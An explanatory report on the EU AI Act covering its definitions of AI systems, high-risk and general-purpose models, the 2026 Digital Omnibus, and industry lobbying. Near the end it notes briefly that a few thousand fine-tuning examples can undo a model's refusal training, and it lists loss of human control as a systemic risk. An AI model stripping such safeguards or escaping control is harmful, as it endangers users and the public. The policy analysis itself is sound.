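Other associations want firmer protection. ABBL, which represents banks in Luxembourg, wants the Act itself to exclude linear and logistic regression. AFME's *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) repeats that static regression is not AI, partly because it is "non-adaptive", although the Act makes adaptiveness optional. Failing that, it asks that such models not count as high-risk. The Association of German Banks has argued against classifying regression as AI to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation. If the Board agreed, the banks would have an international definition to cite to EU policymakers.

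The Act's definition of an AI system has applied since February 2025, as have its bans. The high-risk duties for credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Neither the bans nor these duties apply to a system that falls outside the definition.

### Rule engines and spreadsheets

Recital 12 of the AI Act excludes software that simply refuses any loan applicant with three missed payments, because people wrote the rule and the computer only applies it. An expert system might instead combine several hundred rules from experienced loan officers to reach conclusions about cases that no single rule covers. ISO/IEC 22989 classes expert systems as AI, and the Act's "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" appear to include them, even though people wrote every rule.

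The Commission's examples don't draw a clear line between AI and other software. The guidelines present early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a "prominent example" of AI, but later refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". They also exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions with a human-written formula. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), an article on a lawyers' blog, finds no obvious logic behind the examples and concludes that the guidelines have "replicated and magnified" the contradiction in the recital. Companies can cite the passage that suits them. The German committee, for instance, lists "classical expert systems" in health insurance as software that is not AI.

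A spreadsheet forecast is easier to classify. The guidelines exclude standard spreadsheet software without AI functions and forecasts that repeat an average, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's mean. If the spreadsheet fits a straight line to past sales, it is using linear regression, and its status depends on the disputed passage about banks' models. If it sends the sales figures to a neural network, it is part of an AI system. The Commission also excludes simple predictors that technically use machine learning if a basic statistical rule could match their performance, which gives developers a reason to argue that their products are unsophisticated.

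Civil-society groups have asked for broader wording. CAIDP Europe, the European arm of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, proposed a definition covering any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations, decisions or similar outputs. The proposal leaves out the word "infers", so the rule engine and the spreadsheet would probably both count. But CAIDP Europe sent it to the AI Office as a comment on the guidelines, which can't change Article 3(1). The banks, by contrast, had asked for a favourable reading of the existing wording, which the Commission could give.

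Financial companies still struggle to decide which of their systems meet the definition and where the technical boundaries of each system lie, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026).

### Where a model ends and a system begins

The boundary between an AI model and an AI system matters because the AI Act gives different duties to providers of general-purpose models and providers of AI systems. Yet the Act has no general definition of "AI model", and the Commission's guidelines on AI systems do not cover the comparison with general-purpose models. In the material they reviewed, Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Many of those 43 define a model only by its relation to a system.

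They trace part of the confusion to the OECD. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's environment, somewhat as a map represents a town. A separate component, the "operational logic", turned inputs into outputs. The OECD merged the two in 2022 to simplify its framework, and by 2024 it was using "model" for a component of a system, a representation, and almost any function from inputs to outputs. The OECD said that its definition deliberately leaves liability aside, and loose usage does little harm in a non-binding text, but a law that divides duties between companies needs more precise terms.

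Courts and regulators have already faced this problem. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because parts of the application had led the model to produce the material. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, then allowed it back after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have remained embedded in the model, where disclosures could not address it.

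One proposal for neural networks defines a model as the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. It defines a system as one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, the system includes a chatbot's system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to it, and any database in which the chatbot looks things up.

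An output filter is a useful test case for this distinction. Suppose one company trains a language model, and another builds a homework helper on it and adds a filter to block instructions for self-harm. If the filter is a list of forbidden phrases, it contains no trained parameters. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, it is part of the system, and the second company has not changed the model. If the filter is a small neural network trained to recognise dangerous answers, the system contains two models, possibly from different suppliers.

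The second company could instead retrain the original model to refuse the same requests. Pupils might notice no difference, but the company would have changed the model's parameters and might have duties as the provider of a modified model. Without an agreed boundary between the model and the system, the model's developer can blame a harmful answer on the missing filter, while the builder of the homework helper can blame the model.

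## The definition of a high-risk AI system

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, which Article 6 defines. Lawmakers have narrowed this category since the Commission proposed it in 2021. They first let providers of listed systems claim an exemption, and in 2026 they changed the definition of a safety component in regulated products.

### Two routes into the category

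Article 6(1) covers AI in products, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, that are already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The AI system must be such a product itself or a safety component of one, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. Software that looks for tumours on scans may itself be a medical device, while a system that keeps lift doors from closing on passengers is a safety component.

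Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Only the specific uses on the list count. Under employment, the list includes systems that "analyse and filter job applications", but not software that answers new employees' questions about company policy.

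Both routes depend on the provider's intended purpose for the system. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation help to establish that purpose. A provider can't promote an office assistant for screening candidates and then avoid the high-risk category by forbidding that use in its terms of service. Human involvement doesn't change the purpose either, so a loan-scoring system would stay in the category even if a clerk had to confirm each score.

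The guidelines are not binding. The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article from a compliance vendor.

### The duties and who checks them

The provider of a high-risk system must:

- identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life;
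- use training and test data that are relevant and representative, and examine them for bias;
- write technical documentation and make the system keep logs;
- give deployers usable instructions and design the system so that people can oversee and override it;
- achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- run a quality management system, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents.

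Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. Employers must tell workers before using it on them. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to score borrowers or price life and health insurance, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights.

For most Annex III uses, providers check their own systems. A company that sells exam-grading software, for example, follows an internal procedure, declares that the software complies and enters it in an EU database. No outsider has to assess the software before schools buy it. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can require an outside assessor, and their providers may avoid one by fully applying harmonised standards.

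AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law. Some of those laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. For a high-risk system, they may do so only if they have also applied standards or official specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. That is difficult at present, because CEN and CENELEC had finished only one of the AI standards by October 2026, as European Parliament Research reports.

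National market surveillance authorities check systems after they go on sale and can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office takes their place for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a recruitment tool sold by a large model developer.

### From automatic listing to an exemption

Article 6(2) of the 2021 proposal stated that the systems listed in Annex III "shall also be considered high-risk", with no exceptions. Technology trade associations objected that the list would cover software with little effect on anyone, and wanted the classification to depend on actual risk.

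The Council's version of December 2022 exempted a listed system if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision and so unlikely to create a significant risk. The Parliament's version of June 2023 counted a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. But a provider that considered its system harmless had to notify a national authority, which had three months to object. (Lawmakers also considered treating general-purpose models as high-risk, but eventually gave them separate rules.)

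The final Article 6(3) contains four conditions, any one of which can exempt a system. The negotiators dropped the notification and the three-month wait. A provider now makes the assessment alone, keeps a record of it and registers the system.

The Parliament's legal service criticised this approach in October 2023, while negotiators were still working on the conditions. It objected that letting companies judge for themselves whether the duties applied to them would create legal uncertainty and conflicted with the Act's aim of controlling risky systems. More than a hundred civil-society organisations had made a similar argument the month before and asked for the Commission's original wording. An authority can overrule a wrong assessment only after someone notices it, and by then a recruitment tool may have screened thousands of people.

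Defenders of the exemption reply that automatic listing covered trivial tools. Recital 53 of the Act gives the example of software that detects duplicate documents. Putting such software through the full procedure would cost money and protect hardly anyone. This is a good reason to exempt the software, but it doesn't justify letting the provider decide. The Parliament's 2023 version could have exempted the same tools while keeping an early check by an authority.

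Companies got much of what they wanted here, but the evidence that they caused the change is weaker than the evidence about banks and logistic regression. The text moved towards the position that trade associations had stated, but member governments could have reached the same view independently, since they could see that the list included minor tools. Connecting a particular company with the four conditions would require copied wording or a negotiator's testimony.

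### The four conditions and the profiling exception

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that "does not pose a significant risk of harm". In the European Commission's interpretation, the provider has to show that the system meets at least one of the four conditions, which the Commission reads narrowly. The Commission does not treat the quoted phrase as a separate test, so a provider can't rely on good trial results to argue that its ranking tool is harmless. A system that meets one of the conditions can be exempt even if some risk remains.

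The Commission's draft includes these examples:

| Condition | Meets it | Doesn't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
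| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit checks for quality control | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| It prepares for an assessment | Pointing an official to the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

The condition on past decisions is the most permissive. Software may compare a teacher's grades with earlier ones and point out an anomaly, and the teacher may then change a grade. But the teacher must finish grading before the comparison, and the software's output must undergo "proper human review" before any grade is changed. The Commission takes this to mean that the reviewer reconsiders the original evidence along with the software's finding.

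A provider can't get the exemption by dividing a product into small parts. If several modules combine to influence a decision about a person, the Commission assesses them as one system. It applies the same reasoning to AI agents that work together.

A system that profiles people can't be exempted, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it may involve no judgement or prediction. One of the Commission's examples is a system that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. It might have qualified for the exemption, but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

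A provider that claims the exemption must explain in writing which condition applies and why the system doesn't profile anyone. Authorities can ask for this document, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the duties.

### Four versions of a recruitment tool

The differences are easier to see in a single product, such as a tool that a software company sells to employers for sorting job applications. Sorting job applications is a listed use, so every version below starts in the high-risk category.

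The simplest version converts CVs into a common file format. The Commission regards this as a preparatory task because the tool doesn't evaluate what the CVs contain. The high-risk duties don't apply, although the company still has to record its reasoning and register the tool.

Another version flags applications with missing documents so that the employer can ask for them. The Commission accepts a similar function, returning incomplete forms to applicants, as a narrow procedural task, so the duties don't apply to this version either. If the tool discarded incomplete applications without notice, it would restrict who gets considered, and the company would probably lose the exemption.

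All the duties apply to a version that ranks the candidates, because a ranking is a judgement about each applicant and influences whom the employer interviews. In a very similar example, the Commission says the duties apply even when recruiters are free to ignore the ranking, because it is still the main basis for their decision.

The last version adds a note to each applicant's file instead of ranking applicants. The note estimates the applicant's reliability from employment gaps and social media posts. The company might describe the notes as preparatory material for the recruiter, but the tool evaluates individuals from their personal data. This is profiling, so the duties apply regardless of the four conditions. Many ranking tools also profile applicants, and they would be high-risk for both reasons.

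The draft exempts software that organises CVs in a searchable database. It classes this as a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. The software is exempt under either condition, but its provider has to state in the EU database which one applies.

The Commission says a tool that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker falls outside the listed high-risk use if only the jobseeker sees the results. Nearly the same technology is high-risk if an employment agency uses it to decide which vacancies to show its clients.

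### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025. Disagreement over the product laws in Annex I delayed the final deal in the spring.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for Annex III uses, originally due on 2 August 2026 | Start once standards and other support are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Start on 2 December 2027 |
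| Duties for Annex I products, originally due on 2 August 2027 | Start once support is ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | Start on 2 August 2028 |
| Registration of exempted systems | Abolish it | Keep it, with less information |
| Definition of "safety component" | No change | Narrower |
| Machinery | Remains directly under the AI Act | Moves to the machinery law |

A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Commission planned to link the start of the duties to readiness, but that fixed delays replaced this plan. Companies therefore know when the duties start, which is the latest date the Commission had proposed.

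The postponement delays the duties without changing which systems are high-risk, but it may permanently exempt some systems. The Act covers a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union added in a recital that selling a single unit before the date is enough to protect later units of the same type and model. A company that sells one copy of its ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that version for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Other software may lose the protection if it is updated frequently, depending on what counts as a significant change.

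IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU businesses were among those who had lobbied for a two-year pause. The Omnibus postponed the rules by sixteen months for Annex III uses and twelve for products. The timing is consistent with influence, but lawmakers had another strong reason to delay, because the standards were late and so were many of the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. IAPP also attributes the hurry to adopt the Omnibus partly to the Commission's delay in issuing its guidelines. The campaign may well have affected the length of the postponement, but some delay was likely without it.

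Digital-rights groups opposed both the postponement and the plan to abolish registration for exempted systems. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities also advised against ending registration. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, removed from the form the list of countries where the system is on sale and the short summary of why the provider considers it exempt. The public will be able to see which condition for exemption a provider relies on, but not its reasons. Authorities can still demand the full assessment.

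The new wording on safety components changes the definition. A component already qualified if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The Omnibus specifies that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. It also excludes systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control, unless their failure would be dangerous. Software that assigns lifts to floors to shorten waiting times would normally be excluded, but it would count as a safety component if a fault could move a lift while its doors were open. Because this failure test applies whatever the software's purpose, it limits how much a provider can gain by describing its product favourably.

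In a related change, Article 6(1) no longer makes AI high-risk when the product containing it needs an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as possible radio interference.

The Omnibus keeps AI safety components in industrial robots and other machines high-risk, but most of the AI Act no longer applies to them directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers had complained about overlapping rules, and lawmakers wanted to remove them. Lawmakers promised the same level of protection, but whether workers get it depends on requirements the Commission has yet to write. For the other product laws that apply alongside the AI Act, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify which of the Act's duties it can limit where those laws protect people equally well.

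*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported complaints from business that the wider simplification programme, which includes the Omnibus, was too slow, and from digital-rights groups that it went too far. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), a legal commentary, argued that the EU asks too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly provided more time.

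The Omnibus did not change the uses in Annex III or the four exempting conditions. Banks had sought an exception for regression-based credit scoring, with the European Central Bank's support, but did not get it. They may have another chance, because the Commission can change the uses and the conditions through delegated acts, within limits set by the AI Act. A delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the deadline.

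## The definitions of general-purpose AI and systemic risk

A language model can write a poem for one customer and rank job applicants for another. The AI Act's high-risk category depends on a system's intended purpose, so it is hard to apply to a model whose developer may intend nothing more specific than answering questions. From 2021 to 2023, the EU institutions argued over whether developers of such models should have duties of their own. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and two European start-ups lobbied them on the question.

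### How the term entered the Act

| Text | Term | Duties of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None | None, unless it sold the model for a high-risk use |
| Slovenian presidency of the Council, November 2021 | "General purpose AI system" | None, by explicit exemption |
| French presidency of the Council, May 2022 | "General purpose AI system" | Most high-risk requirements, if the system might serve a high-risk use |
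| Council, December 2022 | "General purpose AI system" | High-risk requirements, after the Commission had adapted them |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "Foundation model" | A separate, lighter set |
| Final Act, 2024 | "General-purpose AI model" | Documentation for most, risk management for the most capable |

The Commission's proposal put the duties on whoever sold a product for a high-risk use. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on a purchased model would have had to vouch for training data it had never seen.

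The government that holds the Council presidency, which rotates every six months, writes the Council's drafts. Slovenia held it in late 2021 and made explicit that developers of general-purpose systems had no duties. Under the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), such a system had no "intended purpose" in the legal sense, and selling one "should not trigger any of the requirements". The recital, reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), described these systems by functions like speech recognition, question answering and translation.

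France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the exemption. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) required developers of any general-purpose system that "may be used" for a high-risk purpose to manage risks, control the quality of training data, write documentation and instructions, and achieve suitable accuracy and cybersecurity. They did not have to build in logging or human oversight, they could check their own compliance, and small and medium-sized companies were exempt. A developer could also avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".

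The Council's common position of December 2022 kept this approach but left the details to a later Commission act. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days earlier, and Parliament had to settle its own position while the public was discovering it. In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Parliament instead adopted the term "foundation model", which came from a Stanford University paper about models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Developers of foundation models would have to assess and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, and developers of generative models would also have to disclose copyrighted training material. An April draft, the *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), excluded "simple multi-purpose AI systems" that could not be adapted to a wide range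 of tasks.

The final term combines the Council's "general-purpose" with Parliament's "model".

### What Google and OpenAI asked for

Google welcomed the Commission's proposal in 2021. It also asked lawmakers to distinguish the providers of general-purpose AI from "deployers", the businesses that use it, according to Williams's article *Inside Europe's fight for ethical AI* in the British magazine New Statesman. Google would only have to give deployers information to help them comply. Williams wrote that the Slovenian presidency "appeared to heed the industry's advice" a few months later.

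The text did move towards Google's position, but there is little evidence that Google caused the change. Eighteen member states had sent Slovenia written comments before it produced the draft. The Commission's proposal also tied high-risk duties to a product's intended purpose, so a drafter could have concluded independently that those duties did not apply to a product with no particular purpose. The final Act does replace the proposal's "user" with "deployer", but it does not divide responsibilities the way Google wanted. A company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model counts as a provider, and the model's developer has duties too.

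The Slovenian text drew a backlash because it gave duties to companies that couldn't carry them out. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told Williams that it "dumped all the effort and liability on small downstream deployers", who could neither see inside the model nor fix it. DigitalEurope, a trade association, objected to the French replacement because most customers would never use the models for high-risk purposes. Both points are sound. Only the developer can change the training data, and only the customer knows what the product is for, so a law that puts every duty on one of them will require something that party can't do.

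OpenAI's requests are better documented. Three of its employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and, according to the official record, were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. In September the company sent officials a seven-page paper, which Perrigo (2023) published in TIME with *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI made four main requests:

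| OpenAI's request | What happened |
|---|---|
| Let developers keep the exemption for ruling out high-risk uses even if they foresee misuse, provided they assess and reduce it | The Council kept its stricter clause in December 2022; the final Act dropped the whole scheme |
| Don't list generators of human-like text and video as high-risk | Parliament left them off the list in June 2023 |
| Limit the education and employment categories to systems with a material effect on people's opportunities | The Council and Parliament both added ways out of the high-risk category |
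| Don't require a new assessment after a change made for safety | The Act exempts changes planned at the first assessment, but not safety changes in general |

The company had a good argument against the misuse clause. A developer that studied how people might abuse its model would find reasons to expect abuse and lose the exemption, while one that never looked into it would keep the exemption. The Council left the clause in despite the company's request.

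OpenAI had more success with its request about generated text. It objected to a proposal from Parliament's committees to list systems whose text would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", arguing that the Act's labelling rules were enough. The text that Parliament approved nine months later did not list these systems. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, told Perrigo. But no copied phrase or official's account ties the change to OpenAI in particular. OpenAI had sent its paper to Commission and Council officials, and six months later Parliament's lead negotiators were still proposing something similar. Other members of Parliament opposed it, including Axel Voss, a conservative, who complained that it would make "numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". Google and Microsoft had also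 lobbied against strict duties for the makers of general-purpose systems.

OpenAI told Perrigo that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers. Officials who ask for a company's view may well use it, so the request doesn't make influence less likely. OpenAI also said it had supported the separate category for foundation models, which spared its products the full high-risk requirements.

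Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that an exemption added after September 2022, for systems that merely assist human decisions, "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Trade associations had sought the same exemption, so OpenAI's paper is one of several possible causes.

### The dispute over foundation models in 2023

Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission began meeting in June 2023 to agree on a single text. Campaigners obtained several company papers from this period through a freedom of information request to the Swedish government and described them in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023).

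In September Google wanted rules only for the most capable foundation models, and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses". Microsoft preferred Parliament's approach to the Council's but asked that "references to independent experts" be removed. By October the negotiators were considering a special tier for "very capable foundation models", with regular outside audits. Google asked them to reject the tier. In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft wanted the Act to focus "only on the most capable category of models".

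Microsoft's request resembles the final Act, which puts its heaviest duties on the most capable models, but the idea of a top tier probably didn't come from this paper. Negotiators had already begun to discuss the tier when Microsoft wrote, four days before the press reported on it. The timing is evidence of privileged access, and Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the company had inside knowledge. Microsoft didn't get the other half of its request, since less capable models still have some duties.

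Microsoft's request about independent experts was more successful. The final Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, but not to involve anyone from outside the company. The US government had also lobbied on this point, suggesting in August 2023 that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. Microsoft and the US government had both recorded their positions before the text changed, so it is hard to tell which had more influence. It is also hard to tell whether Microsoft had any part in the American request.

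At a Council working group on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy suddenly opposed any regulation of foundation models, "under pressure from national AI companies", according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

Later that month Italy, France and Germany circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such". For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short document describing a model's capabilities, limits and testing. Developers would face no sanctions at first, and could face them later only for repeated breaches they had not corrected.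 The governments also opposed a two-tier approach. Fortune (2023) explained that under their plan the Act could have covered the ChatGPT application but not GPT-4, the model inside it.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and industrial policy

Two start-ups stood to gain from this plan: Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023, and Aleph Alpha, a German company with money from SAP and Bosch. Corporate Europe Observatory says they "tipped the scales" against stricter rules.

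There is strong evidence that Aleph Alpha and Mistral influenced the German and French governments. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In lobby papers obtained by the campaign group LobbyControl, it insisted that the law should regulate applications and not models, which became the German position. Mistral's chief lobbyist was Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022. As a minister he had said "we need more regulation", but in 2023 he warned that the planned rules would effectively ban European language models. Mistral and another start-up, Dust, also attended a dinner with President Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that "the highest instance of the state" had based an announcement on a remark he had made the week before. He did not say that the announcement concerned the AI Act.

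The rival explanation is industrial policy. The three governments wrote that they wanted European companies to "emerge and carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". They might have protected promising start-ups without being asked. France's change of position fits this account: the strict draft of May 2022 appeared under its presidency, when it had no Mistral to protect. (A presidency is supposed to broker a compromise, so that draft may not have represented what France itself wanted.)

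Industrial policy explains why the governments wanted to help their start-ups. It explains less well how they decided which rules would hurt those start-ups, and the most likely source for that is the companies' papers and meetings. But Microsoft and OpenAI had already made the same argument as Aleph Alpha, urging the Commission to regulate uses and not the technology, so the wording alone is not enough to tell who persuaded the German government.

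The effect on the final definition is less certain. The Act includes a two-tier system, binding duties and fines, which the three governments had opposed most firmly. It does spare developers of less capable models the duty to assess and reduce risks, which Parliament's text had imposed on them. But TIME reported that the Commission had already proposed a two-tier compromise, which the three governments then disavowed. Negotiators were therefore moving towards lighter duties for most models before the paper appeared. The paper may have made those duties lighter still, and Parliament had less room to refuse because three large member states were threatening the whole deal.

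Both start-ups were content with the result. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, credited "significant improvements on the finish line". Their satisfaction is consistent with their having influenced the compromise, but they could have said the same if they had not.

### The final definitions and duties

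The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) sets out the definition in Article 3(63). A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of "a variety of downstream systems or applications". The definition applies regardless of how a company releases the model, but it excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

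Providers of these models must:

- write technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The Act excuses the providers of some open-source models from the first two duties.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also be able to spread widely through products built on the models, and it must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a model that has them today could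 lose that status once others overtake it.

Providers of models with systemic risk have all the duties above, and must also:

- notify the Commission;
- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

These rules have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to the same maximum as for high-risk systems.

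### The presumption at 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. For most language models, developers can estimate the total from a simple formula:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. If a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) is trained on 10 trillion tokens (10^13), the estimate is 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens doubles the estimate to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption applies.

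Under a recital, the total includes the compute used for the main training run and for all other activities meant to improve the model before release, such as generating artificial training data and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). A developer whose main training run used 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore pass the threshold through this additional work.

Training compute is a convenient test because a developer can calculate it in advance and an official can check it without agreeing with the developer about what "advanced" means. But it doesn't measure what a model can do, and better training methods can produce a more capable model with less compute. The European Commission accepts that models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks because of their reach or the tools and software that people connect to them.

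Others besides companies wanted such a threshold. During the negotiations, a group called RCG published a position paper proposing a tier "initially defined by compute-based thresholds". RCG argued that a law covering only a handful of developers could justify even stricter duties for them. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory counted only one model above the threshold, GPT-4. The threshold therefore suited Mistral and Aleph Alpha at the time, although a fixed threshold covers more models as developers use more computing. A policy expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues in early 2024 described attempts to raise it. Neither of the two example models would have come close to a threshold of 10^26.

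A provider can contest the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and it may attach evidence that its model is an exception whose particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. A company might have used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on an inefficient design and produced a model well behind the leading ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons.

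The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, abilities and number of users, among other things.

The European Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act. According to its *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of July 2026, the reasons for a change include "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Critics of the companies can use this wording to argue that the threshold should fall if better methods make smaller training runs dangerous, while companies can use it to argue that the threshold should rise if every ordinary model eventually passes 10^25 floating-point operations. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 did not change the threshold.

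### Smaller models and modified models

The definition in Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" but sets no numerical threshold for it. Developers couldn't tell whether a small language model was general enough, so the Commission offered a test in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025.

The Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model is that its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. By the formula above, a model with one billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens (6 × 10^22) is below this threshold, and a model with two billion (1.2 × 10^23) is above it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission's own examples have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters.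 A model that is too narrow, such as one that only transcribes speech, isn't general-purpose however much computing its developer used.

The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft had a lower figure, 10^22. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, describes an "interesting evolution" on several points. The tenfold increase freed the developers of many small models from the documentation and copyright duties. But it also removed models from the definition that few people would call general-purpose, so the change alone isn't evidence of industry influence.

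The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the example model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 4 × 10^24. To reach that by further training, a company would have to train the model on almost seven trillion more tokens. A hospital supplier that fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of medical text uses about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or one part in 20,000 of the original, and has no duties as a model provider. If a company can't find out how much computing the original took, the limit is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 10^23 for others.

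A company that crosses the threshold by modifying the example model takes on the duties for systemic risk. If it modifies an ordinary general-purpose model instead, it only has to document its own changes.

The Commission's reason, quoted by PYMNTS, is that not every modification needs to make the modifier a provider. The rule spares thousands of small companies from paperwork, but compute is a poor guide to how much a change affects safety. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a few thousand examples can undo that training. Someone who did this to the example model would stay far below a third of its compute, as would the company with the homework helper, which retrains a model to refuse questions about self-harm. The rule treats the two changes alike, although the first makes the model more dangerous and the second makes it safer. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes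 guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* stresses that the criteria are only indicative, so the Commission could still treat an unusual case differently.

### The Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks, but those risks are listed in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice rather than in the Act itself. Independent experts submitted the Code to the Commission on 10 July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes the Code as practical guidance on the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

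Signatories must always assess four systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- help with large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

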